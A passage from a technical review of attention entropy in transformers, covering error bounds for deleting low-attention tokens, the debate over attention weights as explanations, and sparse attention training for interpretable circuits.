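Suppose that the deleted tokens had a total attention weight of m. Let a be the average value vector of the kept tokens, weighted by attention, and b the same average for the deleted tokens. The head's original output is

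o = (1 − m)a + mb

Deletion as Mudarisov and colleagues performed it leaves (1 − m)a, so the output changes by mb. A different method, renormalisation, divides the kept weights by 1 − m so that they sum to 1 again. The new output is a, and the change is

o − a = m(b − a)

If no value vector is longer than V, neither a nor b can be longer than V, because both are weighted averages of value vectors. Their difference is therefore at most 2V long, so removing weight m and renormalising changes the output by at most 2Vm.

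*EntroPrefill* (Inbasekaran, 2026) proves this bound and shows that no smaller one holds in general. The bound is reached when all the value vectors have length V, with the kept ones all pointing in one direction and the deleted ones all pointing in the opposite direction. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also gives the exact formula and proves that m is the total variation distance between the old and new weights, which is half the sum of their absolute differences.

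N2 alone guarantees a small change in output only when it is very close to 1. The largest weight is at least 1/N2, so a head with an N2 of 1.05 gives one token at least 0.952 of its attention. Keeping only that token changes the output by at most 0.095V. With an N2 of 2, this bound rises to V.

Without renormalisation, the worst-case change is Vm, half as large, but in practice renormalising often changes the output less. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) splits the error into the contribution of the dropped tokens, here mb, and the effect of rescaling the others, here −ma. When a and b are similar, these terms nearly cancel.

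The table shows how many tokens the models need on OpenWebText with and without renormalisation.

| Model | 5%, weights unchanged | 5%, renormalised | 10%, weights unchanged | 10%, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 | 206 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

Most of Gemma-7B's 226 tokens probably kept the head outputs at their usual size and did not supply information that the top seven lacked. Mudarisov and colleagues could not confirm that the two sets of runs used identical text windows, but a difference in the windows is unlikely to explain a drop from 226 to 7.

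Renormalising also removes much of the growth in the BABILong test. When the background grows from zero to 4,000 tokens, the count stays at 16 for Qwen-2.5-7B and at 32 for Gemma-7B, and rises from 8 to 16 for Mistral-7B. But with tokens ranked by weight times value length, renormalising raised Mistral-7B's count at 10 per cent from 9 to 11.

### When every value vector is the same

A head can attend to many more tokens than are needed to produce its output. As an extreme case, suppose that a head attends equally to 1,000 tokens, so N2 is 1,000, and that every token has the same value vector v. The output is v. Keeping any one token and renormalising also gives v, so deleting the other 999 does not change the output. The same holds for every other distribution of weights, whatever its effective count.

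Without renormalisation, keeping one token gives an output of v/1,000. If the model still works when the output is 10 per cent too short, the head must keep 900 tokens. The same head therefore has a deletion count of 1 or 900, depending on whether the weights are renormalised, although its tokens carry only one piece of information. Mudarisov and colleagues prove a version of this result with an explicit loss and conclude that a growing deletion count doesn't show that a model uses more distinct information.

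### Why a low N2 may not be enough

Many small weights can add up to a large share of the attention. The head in the earlier example, with one weight of 0.7 and 999 small ones, has an N2 of 2.04, but it takes 667 tokens to account for 90 per cent of its attention.

The gap can be large even without such an extreme split. For independent Gaussian logits with standard deviation σ, Tzachristas and colleagues and Mudarisov and colleagues derive the same share of tokens needed to leave out at most a fraction ε of the attention:

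Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 1,024 tokens with σ = 1.5, N2 is about 108. But it takes about 424 tokens to hold 90 per cent of the attention and 571 to hold 95 per cent.

If σ stays fixed, this number grows in proportion to the input's length. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) likewise finds that, for independent scores, a limit that grows more slowly than the input loses more attention weight as the input lengthens. Its model omits attention sinks and clusters of nearby tokens by design, so real heads may lose less.

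The effect of deleting tokens also depends on their value vectors. Suppose that an attention sink receives 0.7 of the attention and has a value vector of zero, while ten other tokens share the remaining 0.3 equally and all have value vector v. N2 is 2.00 and the output is 0.3v. Keeping only the top two tokens, the sink and one other, reduces the output to 0.03v, or 0.041v after renormalisation. Even with renormalisation, the head loses about 86 per cent of its output.

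A third reason is that errors accumulate across layers. Deleting tokens in one layer changes the vectors that the next layer receives, and therefore that layer's queries, keys, values and top tokens. Inbasekaran bounds the total error by multiplying the error carried over from the previous layer by a factor K, which depends on the layer's parameters, and then adding the layer's new error. If every layer adds 0.01, the bound after 32 layers is 0.32 when K is 1 and 17 when K is 1.2.

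Actual errors may be far smaller, since this is a worst case and K can be very large even if the model is stable in practice. But a bound on one head's output does not usefully bound the model's predictions unless we know how later layers respond.

### Using order-2 entropy to choose what to delete

Inbasekaran proposes using N2 when deleting whole passages from a prompt. The method is intended for models that answer questions from retrieved documents, many of which are irrelevant. It runs the early layers on the entire prompt, deletes some passages, and runs the later layers on the rest.

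The method first leaves out the attention sinks, rescales the remaining weights and computes each head's order-2 entropy, which is ln N2. Heads with lower entropy get more influence over which passages to keep. In the simplest setting, a head's influence is proportional to 1/N2, so a head with an effective count of 2 has 25 times the influence of one with a count of 50. Every head has a minimum influence, so that diffuse heads aren't ignored. The method then removes the passages with the lowest scores, as long as no monitored head loses more than a set amount of attention.

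Inbasekaran doesn't treat low entropy as a sufficient reason to delete the tokens with low attention. A head can concentrate on a false statement, and its entropy contains no information about the direction of the value vectors. A passage that connects two facts may also become relevant only in later layers.

No measure of attention in the early layers, N2 included, can guarantee for every model that deleting a token with low attention causes only a small error. For example, two prompts might differ only in the value of one token, which is V in one and −V in the other. The early layers give this token almost no attention, but a later head gives it nearly all of its attention. Deleting the token makes the model's inputs identical, so the model must produce the same output for both prompts. The correct outputs differ by almost 2V, so at least one answer is wrong by almost V.

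*EntroPrefill* contains proofs but no experiments, so it is still unknown whether heads with a low N2 are better than other heads at identifying the passages a model needs.

### Entropy and deletion across tasks

In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, Synk, Hoover and colleagues (2025) compared attention entropy with the number of tokens needed for different tasks. Their method stores the keys and values of a long prompt and, for each new token, uses only the k prompt tokens with the highest logits. The softmax runs over these k tokens, so their weights sum to 1.

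The experiment used Llama-3-8B and prompts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens to find the smallest share of attention scores that preserved 95 per cent of full-attention performance. Entropy was measured over the first ten tokens the model generated. The last column converts this entropy to an entropy count, assuming natural logarithms.

| Task | Share needed (per cent) | Attention entropy | Entropy count |
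|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one hidden fact | 0.001 | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| Following a chain of variables | 0.11 | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| Answering questions | 0.23 | 2.27 | 9.7 |
| Finding several hidden facts | 0.27 | 2.33 | 10.3 |
| Counting words | 8.87 | 2.68 | 14.6 |

The correlation between the share and the entropy is 0.847, but five tasks are too few to estimate it well, and word counting largely determines the value. The two measures do rank the tasks in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times.

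Entropy is much less useful for predicting how many tokens a task needs. From the first task to the last, the entropy count roughly doubles, while the required share of tokens rises almost 9,000-fold. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, word counting needs about 8,870 tokens, but the entropy count is 15. Perhaps only a few heads spread their attention over all the words to be counted, and averaging over heads hides them.

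The thresholds are uncertain. On a broader set of tasks with prompts of about 131,000 tokens, keeping 128 tokens scored 73.6, close to the 75.2 with full attention, but keeping 8,192 tokens scored only 58.5. The smallest k that passes can therefore pass by luck while larger values fail.

These shares are also not comparable with the deletion counts in the earlier tables. Synk and colleagues renormalised the weights and restricted attention while the model was generating text. In their largest tests, they processed the prompt with full attention, so the stored vectors for the prompt already contained information from all the earlier text.

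*A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (2025) also proposes that keeping only the top tokens works best on tasks with low attention entropy. It finds that a Llama model trained further with top-k attention mostly has lower entropy than the original. This fits the proposal but doesn't test it, because the training both prepared the model for deletion and changed its entropy.

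### A missing comparison, head by head

No published study appears to compare N2 with deletion counts for individual heads. *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* measures how much a single head's output changes when the head keeps only some of its tokens. But it keeps the same tokens for every query instead of each query's top tokens, and a change in output is not the same as a rise in loss.

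Mudarisov and colleagues tried to predict deletion counts for four whole models. The best predictor multiplied the deleted part of each head's output by the gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the model is to that change. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3.4 for a baseline that used only N. The study did not include N2 as a predictor.

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a language model with 124 million parameters. They replaced a head's attention weights with its average pattern over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the content of the tokens. When they did this halfway through training to the quarter of heads whose weights varied least between texts, the final perplexity rose by only 0.77 per cent.

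These heads were more diffuse than others in the same layers, with a normalised entropy of 0.837 compared with 0.678, so a diffuse head may average over many tokens without needing to select any of them. When Li and colleagues replaced one head at a time, the immediate rise in loss tended to be larger for heads whose weights varied more, even after accounting for entropy and layer. Entropy alone therefore doesn't identify which heads depend on the content of the text.

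A direct comparison is feasible, and *ProxyAttn* (2025) gives a reason to make it. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it finds that heads in a Llama model differ mainly in how sparse their attention is, and less in which tokens they favour. If so, giving each head its own limit should work better than using one limit for all. The test could run as follows:

1. Compute N2 for every head on a fixed set of texts and query positions, with and without the attention sinks. Compute N1 and the 90 per cent top-mass count as competing predictors.

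2. Restrict one head at a time to its top 1, 2, 4, 8 and more tokens, leaving all other heads intact. Run each test with and without renormalisation. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B, ten sizes and two methods require 20,480 runs over the texts.

3. Set the tolerance relative to the damage from removing the head entirely. With a fixed tolerance of 1 per cent, most heads would pass with no tokens at all. A better deletion count is the smallest number of tokens that prevents, say, 95 per cent of that damage. Heads whose removal does no measurable damage have no meaningful count and should be left out.

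4. Check whether N2 ranks the heads within each layer in the same order as their deletion counts, and whether it does so better than N1 or the top-mass count.

5. Restrict all heads together, giving each a limit proportional to its N2. Compare the loss with that of a model whose heads share the same total equally. This last step also captures errors that build up across layers, which tests on single heads miss.

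## Whether concentrated attention explains what a model does

Even if N2 predicted how many tokens each head needs, it would not explain how the model uses them. People make at least three claims for concentrated attention: that the map is easier to read, that it shows which inputs mattered for the model's answer, and that it reveals the computation behind the answer. N2 is direct evidence only for readability. When N2 is close to 1, a reader can easily see where most of the attention goes.

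N2 doesn't show which tokens get the weight, because shuffling the weights among the tokens doesn't change it. A head that always attends to the previous token can therefore have the same count, near 1, as a head that attends to a sink and adds almost nothing.

Knowing which token a head attends to is not enough to know what the head computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes how a small transformer continues the repeated sequence A B C A B. An early head attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector at C includes information about B. At the second B, a later "induction" head attends to C because C follows a B, and copies it. Both heads can have an effective count near 1. But the later head's attention map shows only that the second B attends to C, not that this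 depends on the information the earlier head added at C.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions before today's large language models existed. Most of their experiments used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

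Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently.

They used two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They ranked the words by each measure and compared each ranking with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews from IMDb, the average τ between attention and the gradient was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of pairs. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball,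 it was about 0.1, hardly better than chance. The gradient and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". They constructed weights that fell mainly on "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, a confident negative. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling does not change N2, so neither a low N2 nor an unchanged prediction shows that the weights fall on the right words.

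*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A two-class classifier also reduces a text to a single number, and with 179 tokens in an average IMDb review, it is easy to find many weightings that give nearly the same number. Finally, attention could be one valid explanation without being the only one.

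Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by forcing the weights to be equal, which makes N2 equal to T. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diagnosing diabetes from hospital records. On three of the six datasets, it fell by less than 0.01. They concluded that two of these three, both containing news or newsgroup texts, were useless for the debate: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

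Next, they trained a much simpler model that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources. One source was an adversarial model, an LSTM they had trained to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
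|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights were not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did much worse than the LSTM's on three datasets but equally well on anaemia. These results are good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on informative words. They are weaker evidence that the LSTM's own predictions depended on those words, because the test measures how useful the weights are to another model.

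Later work left the question open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are mistaken. They propose isolating the part of the attention weights that affects the output, and they say this part is necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context.

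### Different weights can give the same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are generally not identifiable when the input is long.

An attention head can produce the same output from many different sets of weights. If the weights change, they still sum to 1 as long as the changes sum to zero, and the output stays the same as long as the changes, each multiplied by its token's value vector, also sum to zero. In BERT, a head's value vectors have 64 entries, so these conditions amount to 65 equations. With 512 tokens there are 512 unknowns, which leaves at least 447 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

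N2 can differ greatly between weightings that give the same output. For example, three tokens could have the scalar values 0, 1 and 2.

| Attention weights | Output | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

Concentrated attention isn't always this ambiguous. If the head gives all its weight to the token with value 2, no other weights produce an output of 2. In general, when one token has all the weight, other weights can produce the same output only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of other tokens' value vectors.

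It is also debatable how much non-identifiability matters for explanation. The head computed one particular set of weights, and nobody has to infer them from its output. The alternative weights also depend on the value vectors of one input, so a change that has no effect on one text will usually affect another. Still, the proof rules out inferring that a head needed its particular weights to produce its output.

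Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest "effective attention". In BERT, effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two become less correlated as texts get longer. In the middle layers, ordinary attention peaks at the separator token that marks the end of a passage. This peak disappears in effective attention, which suggests that the peak contributes little to the output.

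But effective attention can be hard to interpret. In the three-token example, it is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in every row of the table. The last token gets twice as much effective attention as the middle one, even in the row where the head gives the middle token 98 per cent of its attention. Effective attention also need not sum to 1 and can be negative, so it isn't a distribution, and its effective count can't be computed directly.

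### What a position contains

A head in a deep layer attends to positions, and the vector at each position may contain information from many words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT. For each position, they computed how strongly its vector responds to a small change in each input token and scaled the results to sum to 1.

A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth, and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth and last. N2 counts positions rather than words, so a late head that puts all its attention on the position of the word "bank" has an N2 of 1, even though other words contribute most of the vector at that position.

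The final vectors still carry information about the original words, however. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so each token would contribute only 1.7 per cent if all contributed equally. In the last layer, the position's own token was still the largest single contributor in about 70 per cent of cases. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the final vectors back to the input vectors and could recover 93 per cent of the tokens. Most of the information mixed in from other words came from nearby ones. An attention map can therefore be a reasonable guide to the part of a text that a head uses, even if it is unreliable for single words.

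Jain and Wallace's results fit this account. Besides the LSTM, they tested a model that processes each word separately before attention averages the results. In the classification tasks, the average τ between attention and the gradient was 0.65 to 0.81 for this model and 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM. So attention is a much better guide to important words when each vector it averages contains information from only one word.

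A token's contribution to the output also depends on its value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes value-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. *Contribution Weights* later applied this measure to Llama models. Suppose that one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while ten others each have a weight of 0.01 and a value vector of length 1. N2 is 1.23 for the weights alone and 3.97 for the products, rescaled to sum to 1. This correction still ignores the direction of the value vectors and the mixing of information between tokens in earlier layers.

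### Whether sparse attention is easier to interpret

If diffuse weights were the main obstacle to explanation, forcing attention to be sparse should help. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on three text classification tasks: predicting the sentiment of IMDb reviews, predicting the sentiment of SST sentences, and deciding whether newsgroup posts were about hockey or baseball (20News). They applied attention to the output vectors of two encoders, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer with two layers and one head.

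They made attention sparse with sparsemax, which is α-entmax with α = 2. It chooses the weights s_i, non-negative and summing to 1, that minimise the squared distance to the logits z_i. To vary the degree of sparsity, they used a related function called sparsegen, which in its simplest form minimises

(s₁ − z₁)² + … + (s_T − z_T)² − c × (s₁² + … + s_T²)

for some number c below 1. The last sum is 1/N2, so a positive c directly rewards a low effective count. For the logits 1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0, N2 is 1.79 when c is −1, 1.35 when c is 0 (ordinary sparsemax) and 1 when c is 0.5.

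Meister and colleagues measured influence with gradients and leave-one-out, as Jain and Wallace had. They applied both to the input words and to the encoder's output vectors. The table gives the average τ between attention and the gradient-based measure.

| Model and dataset | Input words, softmax | Input words, sparsemax | Encoder outputs, softmax | Encoder outputs, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
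| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention identified the influential encoder outputs very well, especially in the LSTM, but it did not reliably identify the influential words. Attention's correlation with the input gradient fell in four of the six cases, and its correlation with leave-one-out rose in three and fell in three. On IMDb, the correlation with the input measures fell as sparsegen made attention sparser. Meister and colleagues concluded that sparsity may make attention less plausible as an explanation.

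Part of this decline may come from the correlation measure, τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties. Sparse attention has many ties because most weights are exactly zero, while the gradients of input words rarely tie, so τ-b cannot reach 1 even if the two rankings never disagree. For example, if 10 of 179 tokens have nonzero weights, all different, only 1,735 of the 15,931 token pairs have unequal weights. The highest possible τ-b is then √(1,735/15,931), or 0.33, compared with 1 for a softmax. The LSTM's encoder outputs don't have this problem, because an output with zero weight also has zero influence, so both rankings have the same ties.

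Meister and colleagues also used normalised entropy to measure how many input words influence each encoder output. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and was lower with sparsemax in five of the six cases, but mostly by less than one standard deviation. For a 20News post of average length (115 tokens), even the lowest value, 0.46, corresponds to about nine equally influential words. A zero weight on one encoder output therefore doesn't remove the word at that position, since other outputs contain information about it. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may encourage the encoder to mix words more, but the lower entropies with sparsemax are weak evidence of less mixing.

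Another result is hard to use because either the sign of its correlations or the published interpretation must be wrong. Meister and colleagues computed the entropy of the input words' influence on the final prediction and correlated it with the sparsegen setting c. All six correlations were negative, from −0.409 to −0.935. They interpret this as influence becoming more spread out as attention becomes sparser. But they define c so that larger values make attention sparser, so negative correlations imply that influence became more concentrated.

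Their adversarial experiments are clearer. They pushed the LSTM's attention on IMDb almost as far from the original as the measure of distance allows. Accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent when they kept the original model's other parameters, but was still 90 per cent when they trained a new model to have different attention. Two equally accurate models can therefore have attention maps with almost nothing in common, probably because the new model had moved the relevant information to other positions.

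These experiments give little reason to expect that sparse attention over an encoder's outputs will reveal the important words. The evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to those words is weaker. Meister and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and cited a contrary result from Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made their explanation method more useful. The experiments also used tiny text classifiers, so the results may not carry over to a language model, which has hundreds of heads and has to predict every next word.

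### Removing attention links during training

In the LSTM experiments, the encoder could mix words freely regardless of the attention layer. In a transformer language model, information can move between positions only through attention, so making attention sparse in every layer restricts the mixing. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies this sparsity to language models that have already finished their normal training.

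Their method adds a gate to every link, meaning one query position reading from one visible position in one head. For query q_i and key k_j, the gate is open with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−q_i · k_j))

The model samples each gate as 0 or 1 and multiplies the ordinary softmax weight by it, so a closed gate (a gate of 0) blocks the link completely. The model does not rescale the remaining weights, so they can sum to less than 1. If all the gates for a query are closed, the head adds nothing at that position.

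Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, an L0 penalty (one that counts links regardless of their weights), under the constraint that the model's loss stays at or below a target. When the loss is below the target, training puts more emphasis on closing gates, and when the loss is above it, more emphasis on prediction. The researchers therefore don't have to choose how many links to keep.

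| Model | Text length | Original loss | Target loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 per cent |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 per cent |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 2 and 4 per cent. If the percentages refer to the links that the causal mask allows, an average GPT-2 head has about five open links across a 64-token text. Most queries in most heads attend to no tokens, so N2 is undefined for them. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token was close to zero from layer 5 onwards, which supports the idea that sinks absorb spare attention.

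Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. They gave the model a prompt and a corrupted version with a different right answer, and ranked each component by how much replacing its activity changed the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the top-ranked components, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to keep to preserve 90 per cent of that preference.

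In a task of copying a string of letters, this took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one. Other tasks included working out which of two people receives a gift and completing the documentation of a Python function. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Some of the reduction in links is automatic, since a link that training has closed can't be part of a circuit. The reduction in heads is more informative but much smaller.

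The most detailed example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should continue with "small". To analyse it, Draye and colleagues trained a second network that breaks GPT-2's activity down into features, such as one that responds to words about size. They then traced how the features for "large" raise the probability of "small". In the sparse model, five key-query pairs accounted for 80 per cent of this effect, all carrying information directly from the position of "large" to the end of the prompt. The original model involved more than forty heads.

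Features for both "opposite" and "large" determine the keys at the position of "large", so these five links depend on more than the word "large" itself. Earlier layers must already have moved information about "opposite" to that position. The five links alone don't show this step, which Draye and colleagues found by also tracing what influenced the keys. The result comes from one prompt and relies on a linear approximation of the model.

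Finding a low N2 in an ordinary head is much weaker evidence than closing links in training, for three reasons:

- **Small weights still carry information.** A long tail of them can matter even when N2 is low, but a closed link carries nothing, even if the token's value vector is very long.
- **Information can take many routes.** In GPT-2, which has 12 heads per layer, there are 576 ways to get from position 5 to position 8 in two layers of attention. Low counts make most of these routes weak, but closed links remove nearly all of them, so one can trace the rest.
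- **Training tests whether the remaining links are enough.** The sparse model has to predict text almost as well as the original using only its open links. Nothing comparable follows from a low N2, which is computed without removing anything.

Concentrated attention can be easy to interpret in simple cases. Draye and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to add two-digit numbers while penalising attention links. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the digits it depends on, and in the second, it attended to the carried digit only when there was one. A standard model solved the same problems with attention spread over nearly all the tokens.

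### Whether the sparse model explains the original

Sparse post-training produces a different model, so its circuits may not be those of the original. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and found an overlap of 40 to 50 per cent on two tasks. They don't consider the differences a failure, because they aimed to reorganise the computation into something simpler, not to preserve it. The differences don't matter if someone deploys the sparse model itself, but explaining the original requires further evidence.

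No independent replication of these results appears to have been published, but related work supports the claim that training can shrink circuits. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the least important connections between a model's components and trained a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs without them. Unlike Draye and colleagues, he targeted one behaviour at a time and removed connections between heads and other components instead of links between tokens. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and task, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one a leading method found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

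Senthil Kumar also checked the small circuits against the original model. In 10 of 11 comparisons, they predicted the original model's errors better than circuits of equal size taken from that model itself. In the gift-recipient task, the small circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which had known roles in the original model from earlier research. He describes the circuit as a part of the known mechanism that is sufficient for the task, not a reconstruction of the whole. These results make it more plausible that a simplified model can help explain the original, but they don't validate the circuits of Draye and colleagues, who used a different method.

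Barez and colleagues consider a circuit faithful if it is necessary for a behaviour and sufficient to produce it. In practice, they write, circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. They also warn that researchers tend to show that an explanation is understandable and pay less attention to whether it is faithful. They describe attention-sparse training as making attention patterns interpretable, but Draye is one of the survey's co-authors, so this isn't an independent assessment.

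Draye and colleagues also compared the open links in each head of the sparse GPT-2 with the same number of largest attention weights in the corresponding head of the original model. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the links matched, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads. Some heads may have exchanged roles during training, which would lower the overlap. Even so, the largest weights in the original model's attention maps poorly predicted which links the sparse model kept.
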